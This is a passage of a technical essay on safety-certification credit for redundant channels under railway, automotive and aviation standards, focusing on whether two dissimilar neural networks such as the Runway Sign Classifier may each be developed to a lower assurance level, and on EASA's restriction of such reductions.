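This position is unlikely to change soon. In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to clear up misunderstandings about the artificial intelligence entry. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements. It confirms that the grades apply to functions that run on the railway, and not directly to support tools such as a program that helps engineers write tests.

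### The beta factor

Both the rail standards and the car industry's ISO 26262 derive from IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial electronic safety systems. It offers a way to put a number on common causes, which $2\lambda^2T$ leaves out. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that disable every channel at once. A pair of identical channels then fails at a rate of about

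$$2\big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2 T + \beta\lambda.$$

The left-hand term covers two separate failures that happen to overlap, and $\beta\lambda$ covers shared ones.

The two rail computers in the earlier calculation each fail once in 10,000 hours, with detection within an hour. If 1% of failures affect both computers in a way that comparing them does not reveal, the separate failures still contribute about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, but the shared ones contribute $10^{-2} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$. The pair's failure rate is then about fifty times the earlier figure, which moves it from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 1 range.

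Faster detection would barely help, because the rate of shared failures, $\beta\lambda$, does not depend on the detection time $T$. Making each computer ten times more reliable would cut the rate of separate failures a hundredfold but that of shared failures only tenfold. This pair would need a $\beta$ below 0.08% to stay at SIL 3.

IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating $\beta$, the fraction of failures that the channels share. Engineers score the system on matters such as the physical separation of the channels, the differences between them, maintenance training, and the control of heat and dust. A higher score gives a lower $\beta$, which ranges from about 0.5% to 5% for computers and from about 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. The scores reflect engineering judgement, so the resulting $\beta$ is not a measured rate of shared failures in the system.

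The method works tolerably for hardware because $\lambda$ is based on field records and causes such as heat or poor maintenance recur across many installations. IEC 61508 confines the checklist to hardware for this reason. A program has no comparable $\lambda$ to multiply by $\beta$. For errors in a program that both channels run, $\beta$ is 1. If the channels run different programs, $\beta$ depends on which errors remain and how often the inputs that trigger them occur. If two teams misread the same requirement, their programs may fail together every time, while a typing mistake by one team affects only its own program. An average $\beta$ from earlier projects could therefore be far off for the next pair of programs.

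IEC 61508 handles systematic faults with a separate rule that uses no probabilities. The standard rates each component's "systematic capability", meaning how well its development guards against these faults, on a scale that matches the SILs. If two components each have capability 2, and the system fails only if both have a systematic fault, the manufacturer may treat the pair as having capability 3. An analysis must show that the components are sufficiently independent, and the gain is limited to one level.

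### ASIL decomposition

Part 9 of ISO 26262 lets car makers divide a safety requirement between two elements and develop one or both to a lower automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). This is called ASIL decomposition, and it can lower an element's ASIL by more than one level. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, know of no other way to lower an ASIL once the hazard analysis is complete.

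Car makers can divide an ASIL D requirement in three ways:

| First element | Second element |
|---|---|
| C(D) | A(D) |
| B(D) | B(D) |
| D(D) | QM(D) |

QM (quality management) means ordinary good practice with no ASIL. The letter in brackets is the level of the original safety goal. Engineers develop an element marked B(D) to ASIL B, but because it supports an ASIL D goal, they must still integrate and verify the combined elements at D.

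If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels in every permitted split add up to the original level. D can be split as $3+1$, $2+2$ or $4+0$, and C can be split into B(C) and A(C), which is $2+1$. The levels add as they would if each one reduced the probability of failure by a factor of ten and the two elements failed independently, although an ASIL is not a probability.

Car makers may also split a requirement more than once, which aviation rules forbid. For example, a C(D) requirement can become B(D) and A(D), where the D in brackets still shows the original level.

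The split saves development work. For example, ISO 26262 highly recommends tests at ASIL D showing that every individual condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome, but at ASIL B only tests that take every branch of the program. The limits on random hardware failures do not change, so if the safety goal allows fewer than $10^{-8}$ such failures per hour, the whole system must still meet that figure after the split.

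### Unintended braking

Consider an imaginary car that brakes automatically when it is about to hit something. If it brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead, the vehicle behind may run into it. The manufacturer rates this hazard at ASIL D and requires the car never to brake hard automatically unless a collision is imminent.

One program tracks obstacles with a camera, and another calculates the time to a collision from a radar. The brake controller applies hard braking only if both programs request it, so either program can prevent unwarranted hard braking by itself. ISO 26262 requires that when a safety requirement is split between two components, each can satisfy it alone. The manufacturer can develop both programs to ASIL B(D), but the part of the brake controller that combines their requests remains at ASIL D, because an error there could brake the car without a request from either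 program.

Engineers must then carry out a dependent failure analysis to check for two kinds of link between the programs. In a cascading failure, one program causes the other to fail, for instance by overwriting its memory on a shared chip. In a common-cause failure, a single event or fault disables both. In ISO 26262, "freedom from interference" means that engineers have excluded cascading failures, but ASIL decomposition requires independence, which means excluding common-cause failures too.

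In this car, both programs might use the same speed signal. If it read 130 km/h when the car was doing 60, both could wrongly predict an imminent collision with a distant lorry. The programs might also share a power supply, a software library, a compiler or a gap in their requirements. For example, the requirements might not mention sign gantries, which hang over the road and can look like obstacles from a distance. As in aviation's common mode analysis, the engineers have to deal with each link between the programs or show that it is harmless. They usually do this by argument, without calculating a probability.

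Under ISO 26262, duplicating hardware or software does not generally justify a lower ASIL unless an analysis of dependent failures shows that the copies are sufficiently independent or that the common causes of failure lead to a safe state. Two copies of the same camera program would normally fail this analysis, because both would brake for the same shadow.

Even a successful split helps with only one hazard. Requiring both programs to agree makes the car more likely to fail to brake when it should, since an error in either program is enough to prevent braking. If the manufacturer rates missed braking at ASIL B, both programs need at least B, and splitting the other requirement into C(D) and A(D) would gain nothing. A manufacturer can often justify a low rating for missed braking because the driver still has a brake pedal, but this would be much harder in a car without a driver. The monitors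 in the imaginary aircraft's elevator computers created the same difficulty.

### Comparison with aviation

All four schemes give some credit against systematic faults, but the amounts differ.

| Sector and standard | Credit against systematic faults | Main evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, ARP4754 | Lower levels for independent functions or items, by at most two levels | Separate requirements or designs, and common mode analysis |
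| Rail, EN 50129 | Lower SILs for diverse functions, none for identical channels | Different approaches or technology, and common-cause analysis |
| General industry, IEC 61508 | One extra level for a pair | Common-cause analysis |
| Cars, ISO 26262 | Lower ASILs, down to no ASIL for one element | Dependent failure analysis |

The rules for combining levels can be compared across sectors, although the letters do not stand for equal amounts of work. For the strictest category, aviation allows two members, each one level below the top, while ISO 26262 allows two elements, each two levels below. ISO 26262 also lets one element fall outside the ASIL scheme if the other keeps the full level, whereas no member of an aviation set for a catastrophic failure can fall below C.

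Rail is stricter than aviation about what counts as diversity. Two flight computers with different designs can have lower item levels even if they implement the same control laws. EN 50129 allows lower SILs only for functions that differ in approach or technology, so two programs written from one signalling specification would be unlikely to qualify. ISO 26262 is less specific about how the elements must differ and relies more on the dependent failure analysis.

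In every sector, manufacturers show that two channels are independent against systematic faults mainly with evidence about design and development. Reviewers look at drawings, requirements, tool lists and the organisation of the teams. They do not ask how often the two channels gave the same wrong answer on a large set of inputs. Hardware evidence also includes measurements, since engineers can test insulation or expose the equipment to interference.

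Rail standards come closest to asking for measured behaviour. One architecture approved for SIL 3 and 4 uses diverse electronics and requires parts that "can be demonstrated to fail differently" under systematic faults and common causes. A manufacturer might demonstrate this for two kinds of electronic circuit by injecting faults and recording the results. For software, however, CENELEC admits that nobody can effectively assess diversity. EN 50129 also recommends evidence from service, based on at least ten systems and 100,000 operating hours. That is useful for finding ordinary faults but far too little to observe a coincident failure at SIL 4 rates, which are below one in a hundred million hours.

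Morikawa and Matsubara argue that evidence about the development process is not enough for learned components, whose output can be wrong even if developers followed the process correctly. The car industry has added ISO 21448 to address such limitations and ISO/PAS 8800 to address artificial intelligence. For redundant networks, Morikawa and Matsubara propose at least three components that either use different kinds of input or have different models, training data and development teams. They expect this diversity to reduce systematic failures, but think each network may still need safety measures at the original ASIL.

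## The case for giving dissimilar neural networks the same credit

Under ARP4754, engineers set a channel's level from the severity of the failure and the independence of the channels that guard against it. Neither depends on what is inside a channel, so the procedure would not change if a manufacturer replaced the programs in two flight computers with neural networks. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) describes the standard's objectives as "black-box" goals that do not depend on the components' technology, and concludes that developers can achieve them for learned components with standard methods.

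The credit also makes sense for networks because their errors, like those in a program, are systematic faults. ARP4754 allows lower assurance levels for two independent programs because one team is unlikely to repeat the other's mistake. Two teams that train networks can work even more independently. They can share just a short description of the task, rather than the detailed specification that conventional programmers usually share, along with any mistakes in it. Each team also collects its own images, which largely determine what its network does.

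There may also be no alternative to a second network. Delseny and colleagues note that engineers generally turn to machine learning for functions that no other method performs equally well. A conventional backup for such a function would be much less capable, if anyone could build it at all. If regulators give no credit for a second network, a manufacturer has little reason to pay for one, and the aircraft may fly with a single network that nothing checks.

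### What a network avoids at level D

A reduction from level C to level D helps a network's developers more than it helps developers of ordinary software, because it removes objectives that a network may be unable to meet. Under DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements, which define what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, since programmers can translate its arithmetic directly into source code. The standard's supplement on model-based development, DO-331, allows a similar arrangement for ordinary software.

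From level C upwards, developers must trace low-level requirements to high-level ones, which nobody can do for weights set by a training algorithm. They must also show that their tests cover the low-level requirements and the code. For a conventional program, measuring coverage reveals statements that no test has reached. A network runs the same arithmetic for every image, so testing it on one image can exercise all its code but reveal almost nothing about how it will respond to others.

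Neither obligation applies at level D, where developers mainly test the software against its high-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues checked each objective and found that a network with frozen weights could meet all those for level D. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA has since accepted a case of this kind, agreeing with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

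If two level D networks could together implement a level C function, their developers would not have to solve the tracing and coverage problems for either network.

### The Runway Sign Classifier

The most developed attempt to do this is a system that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel first built a level D version with one network, described in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. The network draws a box around each sign and classifies the sign as mandatory (red) or informational (yellow). An ordinary text-recognition program can then read the sign. The result only informs the pilots, who can still see the sign themselves.

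A level C version would warn the crew or brake the aircraft if it were about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance, but the pilots could still override the system. A version for fully autonomous taxiing would need level B or A.

Dmitriev and colleagues listed dissimilar redundancy as one way to lower the networks in the level C version to level D, citing a 2012 paper on airborne electronic systems. Schumann presented the idea in a slide presentation, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, to the joint SAE and EUROCAE working group that is drafting aviation's machine-learning standard. The Innovative Air Mobility Symposium (2025) lists Dmitriev as a member of that group and as a certification engineer at MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB programming environment.

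Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) make the full argument for the reduction in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*. They combine redundant networks with verification methods specific to machine learning, and present this as an incremental extension of existing practice. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built the level C version and cited the 2022 workflow to justify developing each network to level D. They wrote eight requirements for the architecture, RSC-A1 to RSC-A8.

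| Requirement | Content | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Two dissimilar networks detect signs independently | Used YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN |
| A2 | A safety monitor compares them and inhibits the output if they differ by more than a tolerance | Wrote a monitor that checks the sign class and the overlap of the boxes |
| A3 | The networks have different architectures | Paired a one-stage detector with a two-stage detector |
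| A4 | Training and testing use independent data sets | Generated images with two flight simulators |
| A5 | The programming languages differ | Used MATLAB and Python |
| A6 | The electronic hardware differs | Tested the models without aircraft hardware |
| A7 | Different people implement the networks | Assigned them to different developers |
| A8 | Different people or groups verify the networks | Held peer reviews, but did not describe separate reviewers |

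YOLOv2, which the team reused from the level D study, predicts the boxes and classes in a single pass. Its backbone, the part that extracts visual features, has 19 layers. The team trained it in MATLAB on images from the FlightGear simulator. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain a sign and then classifies them, using a backbone with 50 layers. A different developer trained it with PyTorch, a Python library, on images from the X-Plane simulator. The team stored the two sets of images in separate repositories to keep them from mixing.

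If the two networks report the same class and their boxes overlap enough, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which for boxes $B_1$ and $B_2$ is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_1 \cap B_2)}{\text{area}(B_1 \cup B_2)}.$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. The team set the minimum at 0.32.

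When the failure is a wrong output, this design fits the ARP4754 table. The failure is major and requires both networks to make matching errors, so two independent members at level D are enough. The monitor needs level C because it handles every output and could release a wrong one by itself, but it is a short conventional program.

A missed sign is harder to fit into the table. If either network misses a holding-position sign that the other detects, the monitor inhibits the output and the aircraft does not brake. Either network can therefore remove the protection by itself, just as either program in the imaginary car could prevent necessary braking. Level D would be enough for this failure only if losing the output with an "invalid" signal had a minor effect, for instance because the crew would see the signal and look for signs themselves. Neither the level D study nor the level C study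 included a formal safety assessment.

### Counting the objectives

The team checked the level C version against 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. By its count, it met 14 directly. It covered another four, which concern the finished program, by testing the network models instead of running the program on an aircraft computer. It justified the remaining five by appealing to the architecture.

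According to the team's own detailed analysis, only four of those five depend on the architecture: identifying requirements that the design has added, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, covering the low-level requirements with tests, and covering the program's statements with tests. The fifth concerns data and control flow between software components. The team thought traditional methods could achieve it but left that work out of the study.

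Under ARP4754, a level D item does not have to meet any of the 23 objectives, so the team did more than the reduction requires, which partly supports the case. But the four objectives it could not meet are the ones meant to expose unspecified behaviour. The second network has to compensate for those unmet objectives, and it can do so only where its unspecified behaviour differs from the first network's.

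Even if regulators accepted this argument, it would justify using the networks only for functions up to level C. A function whose failure would be hazardous requires one member at level B or two at level C, and the tracing and coverage problems keep a single network below level C. A manufacturer could not build two level C pairs from four level D networks and then combine them into a level B function, because ARP4754 forbids such repeated splitting.

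Researchers interested in higher levels have therefore looked for other kinds of argument. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) imagine a level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The system has three cameras and uses neural networks to find the runway. Their report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, was sponsored by the FAA but does not represent FAA policy. They base the system's safety case on three "overarching properties": the developers have defined the right behaviour, the system behaves that way, and anything else it does is harmless.

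### Agreement is not independence

To choose the monitor's threshold, Dmitriev and colleagues ran both networks on the FlightGear test images and calculated the IoU between their boxes. They report a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. The second figure must be an error, because a quantity confined between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. They also fitted a Beta distribution, a standard curve for such quantities, with parameters $\alpha = 5.88$ and $\beta = 3.01$. Its mean is indeed 0.66, and its standard deviation is

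$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}} \approx 0.15.$$

They chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. On the fitted curve, only about 2% of images fall below 0.32, and 5% fall below about 0.39. They could apparently have made the monitor somewhat stricter, although disagreements about the sign's class also reduce availability.

Availability limits how often the monitor may interrupt the system, but not how large an error it may let through. Suppose the networks draw boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width. Half of each box overlaps the other, so their IoU is $0.5/1.5 \approx 0.33$, and the monitor accepts them. In the level D study, the team counted a detection as correct only if it overlapped the true box by more than 50%, so the monitor can pass a box that the team's own tests would have rejected.

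Whether the networks deserve certification credit depends on how often both are wrong in a way that the monitor accepts. The IoU between the networks does not measure this, because it is calculated without the correct answer. Two copies of one network would have an IoU of 1 on every sign they detected, including those they placed wrongly. A lower IoU does not demonstrate independence, because the two networks might draw slightly different boxes around every sign they find and still miss the same signs in fog.

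Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of test images. YOLOv2 had been trained on FlightGear scenes, while Faster R-CNN had been trained only on X-Plane scenes. A network often performs worse on images from an unfamiliar source, so Faster R-CNN's boxes may have been less accurate for that reason alone.

Dmitriev and colleagues describe the distribution as normal and consider it consistent with the dissimilarity they built in, but its shape does not show whether errors coincide. *Mitigating potential deviations*, a University of York guide to assuring autonomous systems, identifies the correlation between the components' failures as the key factor in how much design diversity helps. Delseny and colleagues had already called estimating how well dissimilar networks prevent common-mode faults "clearly a challenge".

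The team could have counted joint errors, since its simulation software recorded the true position of every sign. But the tests were too small and too easy for a meaningful count. In the level D study, YOLOv2 had an average precision above 99%, and the simulated test set had about 150 images (30% of 500). At that rate, YOLOv2 would probably make only one or two errors. Faster R-CNN scored 100% on its own test images. If each network failed on 1% of images independently, the team would need about 10,000 images to expect a single joint failure, so finding none among 150 would be weak evidence. Researchers who measure joint error in other networks use much larger test sets.

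### What the two networks share

Using two simulators removes one source of common error. During the level D study, the team traced many detection failures to mistakes in the simulation set-up, which put the true boxes in slightly wrong places, and to a shortage of training images for some conditions. A second simulator with separately generated labels is unlikely to repeat those labelling errors.

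The second set may well repeat the first's gaps in conditions, because the same written requirements govern both. The requirements call for images from three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather and four times of day. They also specify the camera's height and how far it is to one side of the sign. The original FlightGear set included a fourth airport, Anchorage. If the requirements omit a condition, such as a sign partly covered by snow or lit from behind at night, nothing prompts either developer to include it.

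The distance requirement may contain such a gap. In the level D study, the system had to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, and the team says it carried its functional and operational requirements over unchanged. But the data requirements specify only signs between 10 and 16 metres away. A sign at 50 metres is therefore outside the range specified for both data sets, and the second network may be no better trained to recognise it than the first.

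The evidence also comes almost entirely from simulation. For the level D study, the team labelled about 50 real frames, mostly from online videos of taxiing aircraft, and used them to test YOLOv2 and later to train it further. The Faster R-CNN data set contained only simulated scenes, and the team compared the two networks only in simulation. Dirt on the lens, worn paint or glare from a wet taxiway might affect both networks in a way that neither simulator reproduces.

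The two backbones may also share pretraining data. Developers commonly start from a backbone already trained on a large public collection of photographs, such as ImageNet, and then adjust it to their own task. Dmitriev and colleagues do not say whether they did this, but it would be a natural choice with only a few hundred images, since training a 50-layer network from scratch normally takes far more. If both backbones were pretrained on the same photographs, their training data would be independent only in the last stage of training.

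Supporters of the credit can reply that these are weaknesses of one small study and that ordinary common mode analysis would find them. A reviewer would notice the shared data requirements and ask the team to develop them at level C, as they would for any requirements two channels share. The team could write separate data requirements, add real images and train each backbone on different photographs.

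This reply works for the written requirements, because people can review them. It is less convincing for shared pretraining. Under ARP4754, an element that both channels contain must meet the full development assurance level, and the weights of a pretrained backbone are no easier to trace to requirements than those of the finished network. The team would have to eliminate the shared pretraining. Even then, the networks might fail on the same images for reasons that do not appear in any project record, such as a sign that is hard to see.

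### Three networks and the "safe fault"

Morikawa and Matsubara base their automotive proposal on a different rule. ISO 26262 classes a hardware failure that requires three or more independent faults as a "safe fault", which needs no further safety measures because so many faults are very unlikely to coincide. They suggest that wrong outputs from three or more redundant learned components could count as a safe fault too. Each component would need to detect its own errors and stop its output before that output interfered with the others.

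The proposal assumes that the components fail independently and that each seldom fails. Morikawa and Matsubara recognise the second assumption as a technical problem, because hardware parts in safety-critical systems have very low failure rates and neural networks may not.

The difference in rates matters even if independence is perfect. Suppose each of three networks misreads one image in 100. All three misread the same image once in a million images:

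$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}.$$

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a triple error would occur about once every 28 hours. This figure does not predict the error rate of a real system, because consecutive images resemble each other and a car would normally combine several before acting. But it is far higher than the rate of coincident hardware failures that car makers can ignore.

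Morikawa and Matsubara do not claim a lower ASIL for the networks. They compared the proposal with four other safety concepts and scored each for cost and difficulty, where lower is better. Redundant networks scored worst, at 11, because of the work and hardware needed for three independent designs. Adding a separate safety monitor scored 7, and the other three concepts scored between 5 and 7.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

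With more than two networks, a system can outvote a faulty one instead of shutting down. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a formal version of this for AI systems in general, including self-driving cars and chatbots. In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is one in which a component may do anything at all, including sending different answers to different peers. To tolerate $f$ such components, a system needs at least

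$$N = 3f + 1$$

components in total, and at least $2f + 1$ of them must agree before it acts. To survive one faulty network, it would therefore need four networks and agreement among three.

The extra components protect against inconsistent messages. If one trusted monitor receives every network's output directly, as in the Runway Sign Classifier, a network cannot send conflicting outputs to different peers, so three networks are enough to outvote a faulty one among them.

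The mathematics guarantees a correct result only if no more than $f$ components are faulty at the same time, and it gives no reason to believe that trained networks will meet this condition. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee is void if a single flaw affects more than $f$ networks. They recommend using networks with different architectures, training data, hardware and suppliers, but describe producing networks with "guaranteed divergence in failure modes" as an open research question. They report no experiment and do not discuss assurance levels.

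Their own example of a self-driving car illustrates the difficulty. Five modules classify an object on the road by majority vote. Four identify it as a harmless plastic bag and one as a person, so the car drives on. This is the right outcome if the object is a bag, but if it is a person whom four networks have misidentified in the same way, the vote overrules the only module that was correct.

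## Why European aviation guidance withholds the credit

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) sets limits on learned components. The limits apply to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, the part of a system that contains a learned model and its supporting hardware and software. A constituent may not include any item at level A or B, and "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents".

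Under the usual ARP4754 table, a manufacturer can cover a major failure with one item at level C or two independent items at level D. The concept paper appears to rule out the second option if the items are neural networks. If a runway-sign detector needs level C and the manufacturer adds a differently built network, both networks would still need level C.

The paper is not law, and EASA does not yet consider it "definitive or detailed guidance". But the agency can apply it to a project through a certification review item, a document recording how a manufacturer will handle a question that existing rules do not cover. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has already done this with early applications from several manufacturers.

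The "levels" in the paper's title describe how much authority the software has, which is separate from its assurance level. At Level 1, the software assists a person, who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a person supervises and can override it. At Level 3, it works with little or no human supervision. A sign detector would be at Level 1 if it warns the crew and at Level 2 if it brakes the aircraft, though it might need development assurance level C in both cases.

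EASA has covered more of this scale with each issue. Issue 01, released in December 2021, dealt only with Level 1. The February 2023 draft of Issue 02 added Level 2 but covered only supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples (EASA, 2023). The final Issue 02 lets a network act as well as advise, but the limits on assurance levels apply in both cases.

### EASA's two reasons

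EASA says it set the limits because operational experience is limited and some objectives at the highest levels of criticality have no means of compliance yet. A means of compliance is an accepted method of showing that a product meets an objective. The agency says it will revisit the limits once it has gained experience with machine learning, but it does not specify how much experience or what kind.

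There was little experience in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun warning systems as the likely first application, followed by systems that spot other aircraft. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) still described industry as exploring the use of AI to assist aircrew.

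EASA excludes levels A and B because the methods needed to certify machine learning at those levels are missing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of certification methods for machine learning, which found that none was sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification (mathematical proof about a network's behaviour), in-flight monitoring and restrictions on the architecture each satisfy only some of the objectives. A manufacturer aiming for level A would have to combine several methods and persuade the regulator that together they covered every objective.

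This does not explain the ban on reductions, because a manufacturer who replaces one level C network with two at level D does not need the methods that are missing at the highest levels. The manufacturer needs evidence that the two networks are independent. EASA does not give the lack of such evidence as a reason for the ban, but its guidance on safety assessment shows why the evidence would be hard to produce.

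### Why separate evidence about each network is not enough

EASA's replacement for conventional development assurance is learning assurance. This is planned work to find and correct errors in the training process, and to show that the network generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new inputs as on the data its developers already have. Developers measure the error on their own data, $E_{in}$, and add a margin for the difference they should expect in service:

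$$E_{out} \leq E_{in} + \text{margin}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality is one standard way to calculate the margin from $n$ test images not used in training. With 99% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(100)/(2n)}$. For a million images drawn independently from the operating conditions, it is about 0.0015. At ten images a second, this margin alone allows about 55 misread images an hour. Developers can use sharper bounds when errors are rare, and software that combines several images before acting will remove many of the remaining errors. But 55 an hour is far from the limit for a major failure, which is about one in 100,000 flight hours. In a footnote citing the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, EASA acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging.

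EASA also warns that these error rates are averages. A network that misreads an average of 1 in 1,000 images might fail on scattered images for no obvious reason, or on every image taken with the sun low and straight ahead, if such images make up a thousandth of the total.

The difference matters a great deal for a pair of networks. Suppose each has an average error of $10^{-3}$. If both fail whenever the sun is low, the second network never helps, and if their errors never coincide, it can always reveal the first one's. The two averages establish only that

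$$0 \leq P(\text{both wrong}) \leq 10^{-3}.$$

A manufacturer could therefore complete the learning assurance for each network and still not know whether the second one helps. Where the safety assessment needs a number, EASA wants a conservative estimate of the failure probability based on performance measurements. Without a measurement of joint errors, that estimate is the upper end of this range, $10^{-3}$, the error rate of a single network.

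This is the strongest technical case for the ban, but it is an argument against assuming independence, so it would not apply to a manufacturer who had measured the joint errors.

### Which errors a second network could catch

EASA sorts the sources of uncertainty in a learned model into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a condition that the training data do not cover. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. Developers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by adding suitable data, but some aleatory uncertainty will always remain.

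Either kind can affect two networks at once, depending on what the networks share.

| Source of error | Kind | When a second network could help |
|---|---|---|
| A condition missing from the operational design domain | Epistemic | If its developers define the domain separately |
| A condition missing from the training data | Epistemic | If its data have different gaps |
| Sensor noise | Aleatory | If it uses another sensor |
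| Wrong labels | Aleatory | If other people label its data without repeating the same mistakes |

The first row is a problem for anyone seeking credit, because the operational design domain (ODD) is part of the requirements, and two networks with the same function normally share it, along with any gaps in it. Shared requirements must be developed at the full level, which for an ODD means showing that it is complete and that the data cover it.

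*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this evidence a significant engineering hurdle. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, each covering a narrow range of every parameter, and checking that each box contains enough data and that the model behaves stably there. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten parameters, such as visibility, sun angle and distance to the runway, and ten ranges for each, there are $10^{10}$ boxes, so even one image per box would require ten billion. Finding boxes in which two networks fail together would require more, because a single image gives little information about an error rate.

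EASA also expects the system to detect inputs from outside the domain and remain safe, but it admits that the boundary is much harder to find for camera images than for a few sensor readings. It suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, which estimates whether an image resembles the training data. The idea comes from EASA's 2020 report with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a visual landing system. If two networks shared one discriminator and it accepted an unfamiliar scene, both would process that scene.

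EASA has commissioned research on some of these problems. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which EASA says looked for concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. EASA's summary for the September 2026 conference lists the project's topics as generalisation, data completeness and robustness, all of which can be studied in one model at a time. Better methods in these areas might let EASA raise the cap to level B, but would not by themselves show how often two models fail together.

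### Does the ban stop at the edge of a constituent?

EASA tells manufacturers to allocate levels with ARP4754B, "down to the AI/ML constituent level", and forbids reductions for items *within* constituents. It adds that the safety analysis could give different levels to constituents of the same system. A manufacturer might therefore put each of two networks in its own constituent and argue that the ban does not apply.

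On this narrow reading, engineers use the ARP4754 table as usual for everything above the constituents. If the failure is major and the networks are independent, each constituent gets level D, and every item inside it stays at D. The ban would only stop engineers from lowering the level again within a constituent, for example by treating a network and the program that filters its output as two independent items.

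On a broader reading, no learned item may be assigned a lower level because of anything else in the system. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, read the rule this way. They write that EASA allows no credit simply because a learned component is part of a larger system, and that developers must apply the full rigour of the component's assigned level. Their wording still leaves some doubt, since on the narrow reading each network's "assigned level" would already be D.

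The wording favours the narrow reading, because EASA refers to items within constituents rather than to learned items in general, and then immediately allows constituents to have different levels. But that permission may be unrelated to redundancy. An aircraft might have a level C constituent that detects runway signs and a level D constituent that recommends cruising altitudes only because their failures have different effects.

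EASA's reasons favour the broad reading. Limited experience with neural networks is as much a problem when the networks are in separate constituents. A ban that applied only within a constituent would also accomplish little, because manufacturers have some freedom in setting constituent boundaries and could redraw them to avoid it. The joint committee writing aviation's machine-learning standard defines a constituent as a bounded set of "one or more" models, with their data processing, treated as a single entity for assurance. According to the committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a constituent may contain several hardware and software items or be only part of one item.

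An engineer could draw one boundary around two sign-detection networks and the monitor that compares them, which would keep both networks at level C. On the narrow reading, drawing a separate boundary around each network would put both at level D. The aircraft would carry the same equipment in both cases, so where the boundary is drawn should not decide how much evidence the developers must provide.

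The broad reading therefore seems closer to what EASA intended, but a manufacturer could reasonably ask the agency to confirm it.

### Which functions the cap leaves open

The answer makes the most difference for hazardous failures. The table shows how the ARP4754 options apply to two networks with independent designs, neither of which can cause the failure alone.

| Worst effect of the failure | One network | Two networks, broad reading | Two networks, narrow reading |
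|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Hazardous | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, both at C |
| Major | Allowed at C | Allowed, both at C | Allowed, both at D |
| Minor | Allowed at D | Allowed, both at D | Allowed, each by its own effects |

A function whose failure would be catastrophic needs one member at level A or two at level B, and the cap forbids both levels for learned items. Neural networks alone therefore cannot control an elevator on either reading. A function whose failure would be hazardous can use two members at level C, which the cap allows. The narrow reading would therefore let pairs of networks perform a category of functions that a single network cannot, as well as saving work on functions that a single network can perform. If EASA meant to permit this, it would probably have said so explicitly rather than leave it to a reader's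 interpretation of the word "within".

On the narrow reading, a network could also contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, as the level C member beside a conventional channel at level A. That channel would have to be outside the constituent, because the cap applies to every item inside the constituent, including ordinary software.

The cap still allows many useful functions. A network can recommend an altitude, point out another aircraft to the crew, or brake during taxiing if the crew can easily override it, provided that the safety assessment ranks the worst failure as major or less. That ranking depends on the aircraft and how it is operated. Failing to spot traffic, for example, may be much more serious on an aircraft with nobody on board than on one whose pilot is also looking out of the window.

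Ground-based air traffic services use other scales, on which 1 is the strictest level. EASA excludes software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 and 2 and assurance levels (AL) 1 to 3.

### European proposals since 2024

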